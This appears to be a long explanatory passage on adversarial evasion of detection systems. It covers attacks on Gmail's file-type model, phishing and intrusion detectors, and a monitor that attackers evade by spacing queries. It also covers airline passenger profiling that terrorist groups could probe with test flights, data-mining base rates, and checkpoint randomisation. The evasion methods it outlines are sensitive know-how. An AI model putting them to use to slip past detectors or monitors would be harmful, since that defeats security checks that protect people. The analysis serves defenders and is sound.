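Improving the PDF scanner from 99% to 99.9% would raise the overall detection rate only to about 19.0%, because most of the malicious files never reach the scanner. Reducing the share of misdirected files from 90% to 20% would raise it to 81.2%. If the file-type model made almost no mistakes on ordinary files, a developer relying on held-out tests of those files would favor improving the scanner first.

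Adding components doesn't always create this problem. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) describes Facebook's spam detector, which has four layers. The first layers block large-scale automated activity, and few events reach the last one, where neural networks are most useful. An attacker has to get past every layer. If each layer missed half the attacks, and the misses were independent, only one attack in 16 would get through. In Gmail, by contrast, if the file-type model misidentified a file, the file could miss the one scanner that would have caught it.

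### Simple tricks and calculated attacks

The attack on Magika relied on gradients. A gradient shows how a tiny change in each of a model's input numbers would change its output. In a spam filter that adds up word weights, the gradient of the score is the list of weights. A neural network passes its inputs through several layers of calculation, so an attacker normally needs the network or a good copy of it to work out the gradient.

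Researchers have published many attacks of this kind, but there is little evidence that criminals use them. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that criminals usually have easier ways to get what they want. They present Gmail as an exception, where the calculated attack would have been the sensible choice.

Apruzzese and colleagues argue more generally that real attackers use simpler methods. Their paper grew out of a July 2022 seminar where several people from industry remarked that "real attackers guess". The researchers searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident that involved gradients.

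Apruzzese and colleagues then asked a security company for data from its phishing detector, which uses neural networks to spot web pages that imitate well-known brands. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 phishing pages and passed them to human experts. The great majority were unlike anything in the training data. They examined a small subset of the rest and found decades-old tricks, which Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) list in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* as blurring, cropping and misspelling.

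Another case was a 2021 contest in which teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector in as few attempts as possible. The winning team needed 320 attempts and the third-placed team needed 608. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing pages and used no gradients. The winners submitted their solution last, however, and the third-placed team submitted first. A criminal who pays people by the hour might therefore prefer the third-placed team's method, even though it took more attempts.

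Apruzzese and colleagues argue that researchers mostly leave out the money and time that attacks and defences take. Of 1,549 papers at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, 88 dealt with attacks on machine learning or defences against them. Only three of these gave a cost in dollars, and none counted people's time.

Other evidence suggests that crude attacks are common. In interviews for *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021), practitioners described partly automated fraud against systems that use machine learning. A survey, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), concluded that attacks on machine learning were less common than ordinary security incidents. Both studies rely on what practitioners had noticed.

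Attacks that researchers describe as "real-world" are often demonstrations. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) found that academics had carried out many of them without harmful intent, and that some would not have served a real attacker's purpose. Of the four documented cases that Eykholt and colleagues reviewed, only one involved criminals.

| System | Who attacked it | What made the attack possible |
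|---|---|---|
| Clearview AI's face recognition | Security researchers, who showed it was possible | A badly configured server exposed code and passwords |
| Proofpoint's email filter | Security researchers | The company attached the model's scores to emails |
| Kaspersky's malware detector | Kaspersky's own researchers | Users could query the detector freely |
| Face recognition in China's tax system | Two fraudsters | They could keep trying without any penalty |

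The fraudsters used deepfakes in a way that Eykholt and colleagues describe as closer to brute force than to a calculated attack. In all four cases, the attackers could obtain the model or test it as often as they liked. Ordinary security measures, such as protecting servers and limiting attempts, would have made each attack harder.

### What successful evasion hides

The phishing study can't answer the question, because it covered only pages the detector was unsure about. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes one company's detector of this kind, which blocks a page when its confidence that the page imitates a brand is very high, lets the page through when its confidence is low, and sends cases in between to human reviewers. A highly successful evasion gets a low score, so no reviewer sees it.

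Suppose criminals create 1,000 phishing pages using simple tricks and 100 using gradients, with these results:

| Method | Blocked | Sent to reviewers | Let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple tricks | 550 | 400 | 50 |
| Gradients | 0 | 5 | 95 |

Gradient attacks account for only five of the 405 pages that reviewers see (about 1%), but 95 of the 145 pages that get through (about two-thirds). Reviewers could truthfully report that they hardly ever see such attacks, even though these attacks cause most of the failures.

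These numbers are invented, and nobody knows whether the real ones are similar. In their presentation, Apruzzese and colleagues answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)", and they call for research on how to recognise such attacks afterwards. Their evidence does show that simple tricks work against a commercial detector, which gives criminals less reason to try anything more complicated.

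User reports reveal some of what detectors miss. Boulila, Dacier and colleagues (2025), in *A closer look at modern evasive phishing emails*, studied messages from five companies over ten months. All had passed every security layer and were found only because recipients recognised and reported them. The sample therefore leaves out messages that fooled both the filter and the reader, which probably exist. Draganovic and colleagues showed 126 people real phishing pages that had got past a commercial detector, without telling them that the study was about phishing. Many people recognised the badly made pages, but the best ones deceived most participants, including IT experts.

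### Who can reach the model

Which attacks are realistic also depends on what outsiders can access. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 people who worked with AI in industry. Only 4.1% reported that outsiders could both obtain the model and submit inputs to it, which the strongest gradient attacks require. Without the requirement to obtain the model, the figure rose to 34.6%. These figures don't measure how many attacks would succeed.

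An attacker who doesn't have the model has to learn about it by testing inputs, as Lowd and Meek's spammer did. The table compares the number of tests practitioners allowed with the number that 11 published attacks needed. Another 19.1% of practitioners gave no answer.

| Number of tests | Practitioners who allow outsiders this many | Published attacks that need this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
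| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | – |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |

Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers concentrate on a range that is rare in practice. This mismatch matters less than it appears, because an attack that needs 1,000 tests also works on systems that allow more. The last three rows add up to about 24% of practitioners. The survey is also a poor guide to malware detectors, since only 13.7% of respondents worked for cybersecurity companies. It covered access that companies allow, so it leaves out stolen passwords and leaks like the one at Clearview AI.

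Insiders know more than outsiders, but perhaps less than researchers assume. Eykholt and colleagues examined a published attack in which a hospital employee hides improper access to patient records from a detector. The more modest version required the employee to know about 30% of a week's access log, or 24,749 entries. They calculate that a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would know of about 140. Even at ten entries per patient, the total would be only 1,400.

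Defenders can also detect attackers from the inputs they test. Eykholt and colleagues ran attacks on an image classifier and added a monitor that looked for series of nearly identical inputs. When the classifier had already been trained to resist attacks, the monitor caught 93 of 100 attackers who had the model's gradients and 87 of 100 who did not. Attackers could escape the monitor by putting enough ordinary images between their tests, but they had to send many more inputs and guess how far back its memory went. The experiment assumed a single attacker with one account, so a group that split the work between accounts would be harder to catch.

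### Intrusion detectors that outsiders can't see

Network intrusion detectors give outsiders even less information. They send their alerts to the organisation's own staff, so an attacker usually can't tell how the detector classified his traffic. In their 2023 paper, revised in March 2026, elShehaby and Matrawy conclude that this rules out most attacks that depend on repeated testing. They consider two approaches the most practical for an outsider. He can alter his traffic blindly, with inconsistent results, or train a substitute model on similar data and hope that traffic that evades it will also evade the real detector.

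They also found that regular retraining on recent data can make gradient attacks less effective, even when the new data contain no such attacks. An attack calculated for an earlier version of a model may not work on its replacement.

In a second paper, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), elShehaby and Matrawy asked which neural networks resist gradient attacks best without any special defence. They tested about 2,200 configurations on a public dataset of network traffic. The simplest of their attacks changes every feature by the same small amount ε, in whichever direction increases the model's error J:

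x′ = x + ε × sign(gradient of J with respect to x).

The attacks succeeded more often against networks with more layers. Their success rate also rose as the number of features increased from 30 to 123, probably because each extra feature gave the attacker something else to change. Cutting the number to 12 sometimes made the attacks more successful, because the detector then depended heavily on a few features. A simple network with well-chosen features resisted the attacks better than deeper networks trained adversarially.

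Choosing by held-out accuracy would have slightly favoured the deeper networks. With 30 features, the network with one hidden layer was 99.94% accurate on unaltered traffic, and the one with five was close to 100%. The difference in false positives was larger. About 0.9% of the simpler network's alerts were false, compared with 0.02% of the deeper one's. An organisation that hardly ever faces gradient attacks might reasonably choose the deeper network.

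elShehaby and Matrawy gave their attacker full knowledge of the model and let him change its features directly, and they admit that this is highly unrealistic. They argue that a network that resists such a strong attacker will do at least as well against a real one. But this doesn't follow, because their attacker could make only small changes. A real intruder might slow his attack down or switch to a different one, which could change the features by far more than ε. Both papers are drafts that the researchers have circulated for comment.

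### Which attacks to test against

A deployer should start with the simple changes that an experienced criminal would try, because these already get past commercial detectors. Testers should apply these changes to real files, web pages or traffic and run the results through the complete system. Testing Magika alone would have shown that it misidentified some files, but only a test of all of Gmail could show that malware was reaching inboxes.

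Gradient attacks become a priority when outsiders can obtain the model or learn enough to build a good copy. They can do this if the deployer has published the model, installed it on customers' devices or put no limit on how many times they can query it. Gmail, for example, used Magika, a model that Google has published. If outsiders can neither see nor query a model, the deployer can still run gradient attacks with little effort to look for weak components, but the results will be poor evidence of how often criminals are likely to succeed.

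Lunghi and colleagues warn that protecting a model against an absent threat may reduce its accuracy for no good reason. When Nasr and colleagues trained Magika to resist changes of ten bytes, accuracy on ordinary files fell by two percentage points, or 20,000 extra mistakes per million files. The secret key gave better protection with a smaller loss of accuracy, but it works only while it stays secret.

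Estimates of which attacks are practical also need regular updating. The phishing pages and the contest date from 2021 and 2022, and any tool that replaces expert labour makes complicated attacks easier. A deployer can watch for this change by having people check a random sample of the items its detector confidently let through, as well as those it was unsure about. Such checks take a lot of work when attacks are rare. If one in 10,000 of these items is malicious, reviewers will examine about 10,000 on average to find one.

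## Screening airline passengers for terrorists

A malware author can easily change most of a file, but a terrorist can't change his age or how he paid for his past flights. A group with several people willing to carry out the same attack may still get past the classifier by sending someone who is already misclassified as low-risk.

In the late 1990s, the US government introduced a classifier to choose which airline passengers to search thoroughly. Critics have attacked it and later programmes like it on two grounds. One is that a terrorist group can find out which of its members the classifier misses. The other is that terrorists are so rare that even an excellent classifier would flag mostly innocent people, whether or not terrorists tried to evade it.

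### How the first profile worked

In 1997, a White House commission on aviation security recommended using existing databases to separate the large, low-risk majority of passengers from a small minority who deserved more attention. The Federal Aviation Administration and Northwest Airlines finished a system to do this in 1998, and it went into use in 1999 as Computer Assisted Passenger Screening (CAPS). The government kept the details secret, but Chakrabarti and Strauss (2002), in *Carnival Booth*, pieced together an account from news reports, interviews with airport staff and leaks in the congressional record.

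CAPS reportedly compared each passenger's history of ticket purchases with a secret profile of past terrorists. The profile might, for example, give weight to one-way tickets bought with cash. CAPS then flagged the 3% to 8% of passengers on each flight with the highest scores. It also flagged a few at random, which the commission had asked for so that the searches would not single out any one group. These random searches were the only ones that a well-prepared group could not avoid.

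Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, a flag affected only a passenger's checked luggage. Afterwards it could lead to questioning, a body search or a hand search of cabin bags, which passengers would easily notice. Even in 1997, before CAPS was complete, the Microsoft executive Charles Simonyi had worked out that airport staff kept unpacking his bags because his airline had labelled them.

### Learning from test flights

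Chakrabarti and Strauss describe how a terrorist group could get past a system that selects passengers for extra screening. The group sends a member on a flight with no weapon and no plan to do harm, to see whether staff single him out. If they do, the group tries another member. Once it finds someone the system repeatedly lets through, it sends him on the attack.

Suppose an airport has enough staff to search 8% of passengers thoroughly. If it picks them all at random, a terrorist faces an 8% chance of a search on every flight, whatever he has learned from earlier ones. If it picks 6% by profile and 2% at random, a terrorist who knows that he doesn't match the profile faces a chance of about 2%. His chance falls even though the airport carries out as many searches as before and he hasn't changed any of his features.

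A search matters only if it finds the weapon. Chakrabarti and Strauss assume that a thorough search stops an armed terrorist 75% of the time and the ordinary checks stop him 25% of the time. Write C for the probability that the profile selects him. With 2% of passengers also picked at random, his chance of arrest is

0.75 × (0.02 + C) + 0.25 × (0.98 − C) = 0.26 + 0.5C.

Under purely random selection, the probability is 0.75 × 0.08 + 0.25 × 0.92 = 0.29. The profile therefore does better whenever C is above 6%, so it only has to select terrorists more often than it selects passengers in general. The table shows the result if it selects half of the terrorists.

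| How the airport selects 8% of passengers | Arrest of an attacker who has not tested the system | Arrest of an attacker who knows he escapes the profile |
|---|---|---|
| All at random | 29% | 29% |
| 6% by profile, 2% at random | 51% | 26% |

A held-out test on past terrorists who had never tried to evade the profile would give the 51% figure, but the 26% figure applies to a group that probes the system.

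The possible gain from the profile is much larger than the possible loss. On these figures, the profile stops more attackers on average than random selection if at least 12% of them attack without testing it first. But the groups that do test it are probably the best organised, and their attacks may be the most destructive.

Chakrabarti and Strauss also simulated how many test flights a group would need. They did not know the real distribution of scores, so they tried several. In one, terrorists scored 50 out of 100 on average and other passengers 30. In another, with a much better profile, the averages were 70 and 20. They simulated 7,000 attacks for each combination of distribution and number of test flights. The results varied little with the quality of the profile. Once a member had taken four test flights without being flagged, he was less likely to be arrested than under random selection,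 and after six the profile was useless against him.

This result applies once the group has found a member who can escape the profile, and a better profile makes such a person harder to find. If terrorists score 70 on average and ordinary passengers 20, with the spread that Chakrabarti and Strauss assumed, only about one terrorist in six would score low enough to escape a profile that flags the top 6% of ordinary passengers. The simulated group could keep recruiting until it found one, but a real group of four would have only a slightly better than even chance of including one.

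### What the argument takes for granted

The method works only if passengers can see whom the airport selects, the profile stays the same between the test and the attack, test flights are cheap, and the group has several members with different scores.

Chakrabarti and Strauss had reasons to think all four conditions held. Because the Justice Department reviewed the profile only from time to time, they inferred that it rarely changed. A test flight requires little more than a ticket and carries little risk of arrest, since police have no reason to arrest an unarmed passenger who isn't already wanted. A terrorist group needs only a few flights because it only has to learn whether the system flags a particular person, whereas Lowd and Meek's spammer needed thousands of test messages to learn which words would help him.

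Chakrabarti and Strauss cite John Walker Lindh, a young Californian who fought for the Taliban, and Richard Reid, a British citizen accused of trying to blow up an airliner with explosives in his shoes, as evidence that terrorists vary too much to fit one profile. They also cite reports in *Newsweek* that the September 11 hijackers had taken the same flights in the preceding weeks. These trips show that the hijackers rehearsed, but not that they used the results to choose who would take part. *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?* (Martonosi and Barnett, 2006) reports that the profile flagged six of the 19 hijackers on the day, and that staff selected three more because of problems with their travel documents. All nine still boarded. The hijackers may not have cared about being flagged, because the extra checks at the time didn't look for the box cutters they carried.

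An airport can try to make any of the four conditions fail. It could search checked bags out of sight, so passengers don't learn whether it selected them, or change the profile often enough that old test flights don't reliably predict whom it will select. It could also move searches from the profile to random selection. If it picked 3% by profile and 5% at random, a member who escaped the profile would face a 5% chance of a search instead of 2%. But it would then catch fewer of the attackers who had not tested the system.

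### When a test flight puts an attacker off

Chakrabarti and Strauss assume that the group will attack once it has found its best member. Martonosi and Barnett object that an attacker who gets bad news from testing may give up.

They consider a terrorist who acts alone and will attack only if he has at least a 25% chance of success. Ordinary checks stop him 20% of the time and a thorough search stops him 85% of the time. The profile selects him with a probability of 60%, and to keep the example simple, the airport makes no random searches. If he doesn't test the system, his chance of success is

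0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.80 = 41%,

so he goes ahead.

If the terrorist takes a test flight first, there is a 60% chance that staff select him. He then knows that an attack would succeed only 15% of the time, so he gives up. The other 40% of the time, they don't select him, and he attacks with an 80% chance of success. The overall chance of a successful attack is therefore 0.4 × 0.80 = 32%, which is lower than if he had attacked without testing the system.

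The result depends on how much risk the terrorist will accept. If he would attack even with a 10% chance of success, a bad test result would not stop him, and the chance of a successful attack would be 41% with or without a test. If he insisted on a 50% chance, he would stay at home unless he could test the system, so letting him test it would raise the chance of a successful attack from zero to 32%.

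This result also depends on the terrorist being alone. Suppose a group has two people with the same probabilities, and the profile flags each independently. The chance that at least one is not flagged is 1 − 0.6² = 64%, so a group that tests both succeeds 0.64 × 0.80 = 51% of the time, compared with 41% without testing.

Martonosi and Barnett say examples like theirs also exist for several terrorists. They question whether a group's members have independent scores, since independence would mean the intelligence services couldn't recognise any connection between them. If a flag on one member makes flags on his associates more likely, a large group may have no more choice than a small one.

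### Where better checks help most

Write p₁ for the chance that ordinary checks stop an armed attacker and p₂ for the chance that a thorough search does. If random searches are rare, the overall chance of stopping him is approximately

p₁ + C × (p₂ − p₁).

If a thorough search is hardly better than the ordinary checks, p₂ − p₁ is close to zero and it doesn't matter whom the profile selects. Martonosi and Barnett thought that supporters of profiling had paid too little attention to this. In undercover tests at 15 US airports in 2003, screeners repeatedly failed to detect weapons and explosives.

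Everyone goes through the ordinary checks, so improving them raises the chance of stopping an attacker by the full amount of the improvement, provided that thorough searches improve by as much. Improving the profile raises that chance only in proportion to p₂ − p₁. Martonosi and Barnett suggest, as educated guesses, that the profile selects 50% of terrorists (C), ordinary checks stop 20% of attackers (p₁) and thorough searches stop 50% (p₂), which gives a 35% chance of stopping an attacker. To raise this to 40%, the airport could improve both kinds of screening by five percentage points or use a profile that selects about 67% of terrorists. If a terrorist group sends a member who is known to escape the profile, C is zero and improving p₂ does nothing, so only better ordinary checks or more random searches would help.

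Deterrence could double the benefit of better screening. Martonosi and Barnett assume that the lowest chance of success terrorists would accept is spread evenly between 25% and 75%. Raising the chance of stopping an attacker from 35% to 40% then lowers the chance of a successful attack from 52% to 42%, because fewer attackers try and fewer of those who try succeed. They stress that nobody knows the real numbers, and they leave out what each improvement would cost. Better ordinary checks require new equipment or more time for every passenger, so improving them by five percentage points may cost far more than improving the profile by 17.

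In this model, profiling is most useful when a thorough search finds much more than the ordinary checks do, when attackers act alone or can't easily test the system, and when the prospect of a search deters them.

Chakrabarti and Strauss also favour better ordinary checks, and cite the arrest of Ahmed Ressam in December 1999. He was on his way to bomb Los Angeles airport and had crossed from Canada by ferry under a false name that passed a background check. Diana Dean, a customs officer, noticed during routine questions that he was nervous. Her colleagues searched his car and found explosives in the boot. The case illustrates the limits of database checks, but it doesn't support treating everyone alike, because Dean chose whom to search based on behaviour that Ressam could not easily have tested or controlled.

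### Why marketing is a poor guide

After 2001, several US agencies considered looking for terrorists in much larger collections of data, such as financial and telephone records. Jonas and Harper (2006), in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining*, argued that this would fail. Jonas was an engineer at IBM, and Harper worked at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. They objected to predictive data mining, which searches everyone's records for patterns that are supposed to reveal unknown terrorists. They had no objection to tracing a known suspect's contacts.

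Companies had already spent heavily on similar methods to find customers. Jonas and Harper imagine a discount retailer that opens a shop near Chicago. It studies its best customers, finds that they tend to have two to four children and homes in a certain price range, and sends advertisements to similar families near the new shop. Only a few per cent respond, so the prediction is wrong more than 90% of the time. The retailer can still make money, because each mistake costs it about a dollar and takes up a few seconds of a family's time. If investigators were wrong as often, they would spend years on innocent people, whose privacy and freedom would suffer.

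Retailers can also learn from millions of purchases, and banks from many thousands of known frauds a year. Jonas and Harper count only one or two major terrorist incidents every few years, each planned differently, and conclude that no reliable pattern exists. They also argue that investigating anyone whose behaviour is unusual could be worse than searching at random, because terrorists could defeat it by behaving as normally as possible.

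Jonas and Harper write almost nothing else about evasion, though it is the sharpest contrast with marketing. A family that might like the new shop has no reason to hide the number of its children. The September 11 hijackers, however, made little effort to hide. According to Jonas and Harper, they used their real names on driving licences and bank accounts, they shared addresses and credit cards, and one was listed in the San Diego telephone directory. Two were already known to the authorities. Jonas and Harper therefore blame the failure on investigators who did not follow up what they knew, and think ordinary detective work might have stopped the attack.

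### A thousand plotters among 300 million people

The share of all cases that are truly of the kind sought is called the base rate. Suppose that 1,000 people in a population of 300 million are plotting an attack, so the base rate is one in 300,000. A test flags 99% of plotters and only 1% of everyone else. It flags

0.99 × 1,000 = 990 plotters

and

0.01 × 299,999,000 ≈ 3 million innocent people.

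Only about one flagged person in 3,000 is a plotter. If checking each flagged person took ten hours, the work would occupy 15,000 investigators for a year. For half the flagged people to be plotters, the test could flag no more than about one innocent person in 300,000.

Overall accuracy hides the problem completely. This test is 99% accurate, while a program that never flagged anyone would be 99.9997% accurate.

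This example assumes that no terrorist tries to evade the screening. The same problem occurs in medicine, where a disease doesn't change its symptoms in response to a test. Jonas and Harper describe a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test with the same error rates. If doctors tested all 300 million people, they would find 297,000 people with the disease but send nearly three million healthy people for a biopsy.

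Evasion can also defeat a classifier when the base rate is high. About 17% of the emails in Dalvi and colleagues' collection were spam, and a simulated spammer got all of it past the ordinary filter.

The table shows the two problems separately. In the rows with evasion, nine in ten plotters have learned to look like other passengers, so the test flags them at the same rate as innocent people.

| Test | Plotters flagged | Innocent people flagged | Innocent people per plotter |
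|---|---|---|---|
| 1% false alarms, no evasion | 990 | 3 million | 3,000 |
| 1% false alarms, with evasion | 108 | 3 million | 28,000 |
| 0.01% false alarms, no evasion | 990 | 30,000 | 30 |
| 0.01% false alarms, with evasion | 99 | 30,000 | 300 |

A test with fewer false alarms makes the list of suspects much shorter, but it doesn't find plotters who have learned to look normal. Features that are harder to fake would find more of them, but if the false alarm rate stayed at 1%, investigators would still have to check three million innocent people.

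### Taipale's reply

Taipale (2007), who ran a research centre on technology and security policy, answered Jonas and Harper in his testimony to a US Senate committee, *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs*. He thought they had misunderstood both marketing and how investigators would use the results.

A marketing model can be useful even if its response rate is low. If 2.5% of all households would respond to an advertisement and 5% of the selected ones do, the model has halved the cost of finding each customer. The ratio of the two rates is called lift, and here it is 2. In the example with 1,000 plotters, the lift is about 99, since plotters make up one in 3,000 of the people flagged and one in 300,000 of the population. Investigators deciding where to start would do far better with the flagged group than with people chosen at random.

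But a list can have a high lift and still be of little use. Jonas and Harper describe how Hank Asher, who owned a data company called Seisint, searched for possible terrorists just after September 11 and produced a list of 1,200 people, five of whom were hijackers. The lift was about 66,000, yet more than 99% of the people on the list were not hijackers. Asher also built his search when people already knew something about who had carried out the attack, so it is poor evidence that he could have found the hijackers beforehand.

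Taipale's main answer to the base-rate problem is to test in stages. In his example, a test that is 99.9% accurate is applied to 300 million people, 3,000 of whom are terrorists, and produces about 100 false alarms for every terrorist found. He argues that a sensible agency would use this first result only to decide whose records to examine more closely.

If the 990 plotters and three million innocent people from the earlier example go through a second test with the same error rates, about 980 plotters and 30,000 innocent people remain. After a third test, about 970 plotters and 300 innocent people remain. The number of innocent people falls this fast only if the tests make unrelated mistakes. If the first test flags an innocent trader because he travels often and sends money abroad, a second test based on similar records will probably flag him again. Each stage also requires the government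 to look more closely at mostly innocent people. Taipale accepted that researchers still had to find out whether such burdens could become small enough for wide use.

Testing in stages also gives an evader more chances to escape. An attacker has to get past every layer of Facebook's spam detector, but in passenger screening a plotter cleared by the first test never reaches the second. Taipale's answer is that if the later stages identify one member of a group, investigators can trace his contacts and find those the first test missed. This would work well against people who share addresses and credit cards, as the hijackers did, but not against someone who plans alone.

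He also disputes that there is too little data to learn from. Attacks are rare, but preparing for one may involve identity theft, front businesses or buying weapons, which are more common. Analysts could build a separate model for each activity and combine them. Red teams could also work out how terrorists would plan an attack, partly from manuals that terrorists publish online. These methods give a model more examples, though most people who steal an identity aren't planning an attack.

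Taipale argues that terrorists who adapt may give themselves away, because avoiding detection takes effort and leaves traces. For example, British forces who set up roadblocks against the IRA also watched the side roads for drivers who turned off to avoid them. The argument is weaker against Chakrabarti and Strauss's method, since the group member who carries out the attack doesn't have to avoid anything and takes a few ordinary flights, as millions of other people do.

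### What the National Academies committee found

A US National Research Council committee concluded in *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008) that identifying terrorists automatically through data mining was "neither feasible as an objective nor desirable" as a goal of technology development. It expected terrorists to deliberately hide, for example by using code words and several identities. It also found little evidence that anyone had properly evaluated the government's existing programmes.

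The committee compared credit scoring with deciding who may board an aircraft. Lenders have long records of people who did and didn't repay. They can tolerate missing a few bad borrowers and have found ways to adjust their models when applicants try to manipulate them. Airport security has records of hardly any past attackers, can't tolerate missing one, and has difficulty adjusting to false documents and aliases.

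The difference comes from the data, not the airport setting. The committee expected machine learning to work well on images of luggage. Passengers often pack forbidden items by mistake, so examples are plentiful, and staff can open a bag to check whether the machine was right. They can also open a random sample of the bags it cleared to measure how much it misses.

A German programme shows how badly profiling people can work. After September 2001, the police drew up a profile based largely on the known hijackers. It covered men aged 18 to 40 who were current or former students, Muslim, legally resident in Germany and from one of 26 countries. About 32,000 people matched. The police compared them with some four million people who had relevant knowledge or access, such as pilots and workers at nuclear plants, which left 1,689. After investigating these people for a year, the police had found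 no terrorists among them. They did arrest seven people suspected of belonging to a terrorist cell in Hamburg, but none fitted the profile. The 1,689 may still have included terrorists whom the police failed to recognise.

The National Research Council committee also warned that a held-out test can't show how well a model will work once terrorists adjust to the model. The committee said an agency should ask what a new method adds to the ones it already uses. A mediocre method that finds people the others miss may be worth more than a better one that finds the same people.

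The committee thought that some methods of detecting terrorists could still be useful even though almost any method can be gamed. It thought agencies should compare how easily people can game each method and how much damage that does. It expected some patterns to be hard to hide. For example, an analyst could count many small purchases of a chemical as one large purchase. The committee also thought that a varied set of methods would leave terrorists fewer ways to escape all of them. Keeping methods secret would make gaming harder too, but the public would then know less about what the government does with its data.

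Overall, the committee came closer to Jonas and Harper than to Taipale. It agreed with them that tracing the contacts of known suspects is useful, and that searching for unusual patterns without good examples would mostly turn up innocent people. But like Taipale, it thought that data mining could help as part of a larger system run by human analysts, and that forcing terrorists to change their methods makes attacks harder. It supported further research, with tests on artificial data and then small trials before any wide use.

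### Passenger screening in 2025 and 2026

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) compares passengers' details with government lists through a programme called Secure Flight. Some of these lists name people the government considers low-risk. According to PolicyRisk's *TSA Tweaks Passenger Info Grab for Secure Flights*, Secure Flight uses lists from federal and other bodies to identify passengers who qualify for faster screening under TSA PreCheck, and sends the result to the airline to print on the boarding pass.

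A passenger can therefore learn how the system has classified her before she reaches the checkpoint. This is convenient for an honest traveller, but it also means a terrorist group would need fewer test flights. Harper (2025), in *Counterterrorism Security Conundrums and the Demerits of Watch-Listing*, told a Senate committee that predicting good behaviour from someone's biography seemed "quite fallible" and open to identity fraud. The case for faster screening is that it frees staff to examine everyone else more carefully. Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much less the faster checks would find and how often staff search trusted passengers at random.

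From 2010 until June 2025, the TSA also ran a programme called Quiet Skies to pick out passengers who might be dangerous. *Trump Administration Poised to End TSA's Quiet Skies Surveillance Program* (Pfalz, 2025) describes how air marshals and analysts identified these travellers and told checkpoint staff who might need extra screening. The government described the programme's criteria only as "risk-based, intelligence-driven rules". Harper points out that both the number of rules and the examples were blacked out in the public version of an inspector general's report.

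Some passengers could tell they had been selected even though the rules were secret. At a September 2025 hearing, Rand Paul, chairman of the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, said that the politician Tulsi Gabbard had noticed more screening when she flew in mid-2024, and that federal agents with dogs had begun to turn up for her flights. Simonyi had also noticed a change in 1997.

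The Department of Homeland Security ended Quiet Skies after accusing the previous administration of using it against political opponents. The department said the programme cost $200 million a year and had not stopped any attacks, according to WORLD's *TSA axes Quiet Skies watchlist program*. Attacks on aircraft are so rare that even a good programme might not have stopped one in 15 years, and Quiet Skies may also have deterred attackers. But the department could point to no direct evidence of a benefit.

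Some of that cost came from false positives. *Americans Deserve Answers on Quiet Skies Surveillance*, from Senator Rand Paul's office, describes an immigration officer who was escorting a man being deported when the officer, not the deportee, triggered surveillance. It also describes an air marshal's wife who spent more than three years on a watchlist after attending a political rally. Following her took a marshal away from a high-risk international flight. Paul was a critic of the programme and these are selected cases, so they can't show how often it made such mistakes.

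Harper prefers checks that work against anyone, because a passenger without a weapon can do little harm whatever his intentions. Martonosi and Barnett's model also supports improving the checks that everyone goes through, and they suggested replacing metal detectors with machines that could also find plastic explosives. Computed tomography scanners, which build a three-dimensional image of a bag, are a more recent improvement of this kind.

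The new scanners are being installed slowly. In *TSA Modernization Testimony* (2026), the US airlines' trade association, A4A, told Congress that the TSA estimated the scanners would not be in place throughout the system until the 2049 financial year at current funding. The association was asking for more money for screening, so it had reason to stress the delay. While only some checkpoints have the new scanners, a terrorist group can choose its airport as well as its attacker, and it can see which machines a checkpoint uses without being searched.

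## Police checkpoints and market inspections that people learn to avoid

A drunk driver can look for a road without police, just as a terrorist group can look for an airport with old scanners. Attacks on aircraft are too rare for an experiment, but drunk driving is common enough for researchers to measure how different police tactics affect it. Economists have run one such trial with the police in India and another with fish inspectors in Chile. Neither trial involved a classifier, but the authorities, like someone deploying one, had to choose between concentrating on the places where they expected the most offences and staying unpredictable.

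### Two roads and one patrol

Suppose 100 people drive home drunk every night, 60 on road A and 40 on road B. The police can set up one checkpoint a night. It catches every drunk driver on that road, and each pays a $100 fine. If the police always choose road A and nobody changes route, they catch 60 drivers a night. If changing route is no trouble, all 60 soon move to road B and the police catch nobody.

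Now suppose the police choose at random each night and pick road A with probability s. Drivers know s but not tonight's choice. A driver who prefers road A expects to pay 100s dollars in fines there. On road B he expects to pay 100(1 − s) dollars, plus a switching cost of k dollars for the longer journey. He stays on road A as long as

100s ≤ 100(1 − s) + k, or s ≤ ½ + k/200.

The police catch the most drivers by setting s exactly at this limit.

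| Cost of switching (k) | Best share of checks on road A | Drivers caught per night | Drivers caught with every check on road A |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 50% | 50 | 0 |
| $20 | 60% | 52 | 0 |
| $60 | 80% | 56 | 0 |
| $100 or more | 100% | 60 | 60 |

If offenders can switch roads without inconvenience, the police should divide their checks equally between the roads, even though road A starts with more offenders. The police can check road A more heavily only to the extent that leaving it would inconvenience offenders.

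The police can also make checkpoints harder to avoid. *Is Crime Displacement Inevitable?* (2025) describes roadblocks in Fortaleza, Brazil. At about 59% of them, some officers are on motorcycles to catch drivers who turn off to avoid the roadblock. These roadblocks stop fewer vehicles as a result. The police also keep each roadblock to between 30 minutes and eight hours, since drivers soon find out where it is.

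Checkpoints are meant to reduce drunk driving, and the number of drivers caught can be a poor measure of whether they do. Suppose driving home drunk is worth $40 to each driver, and drivers stay sober if the expected fine is higher than that. If the police cover both roads equally, the expected fine is $50 on each, so everyone stays sober and the police catch nobody.

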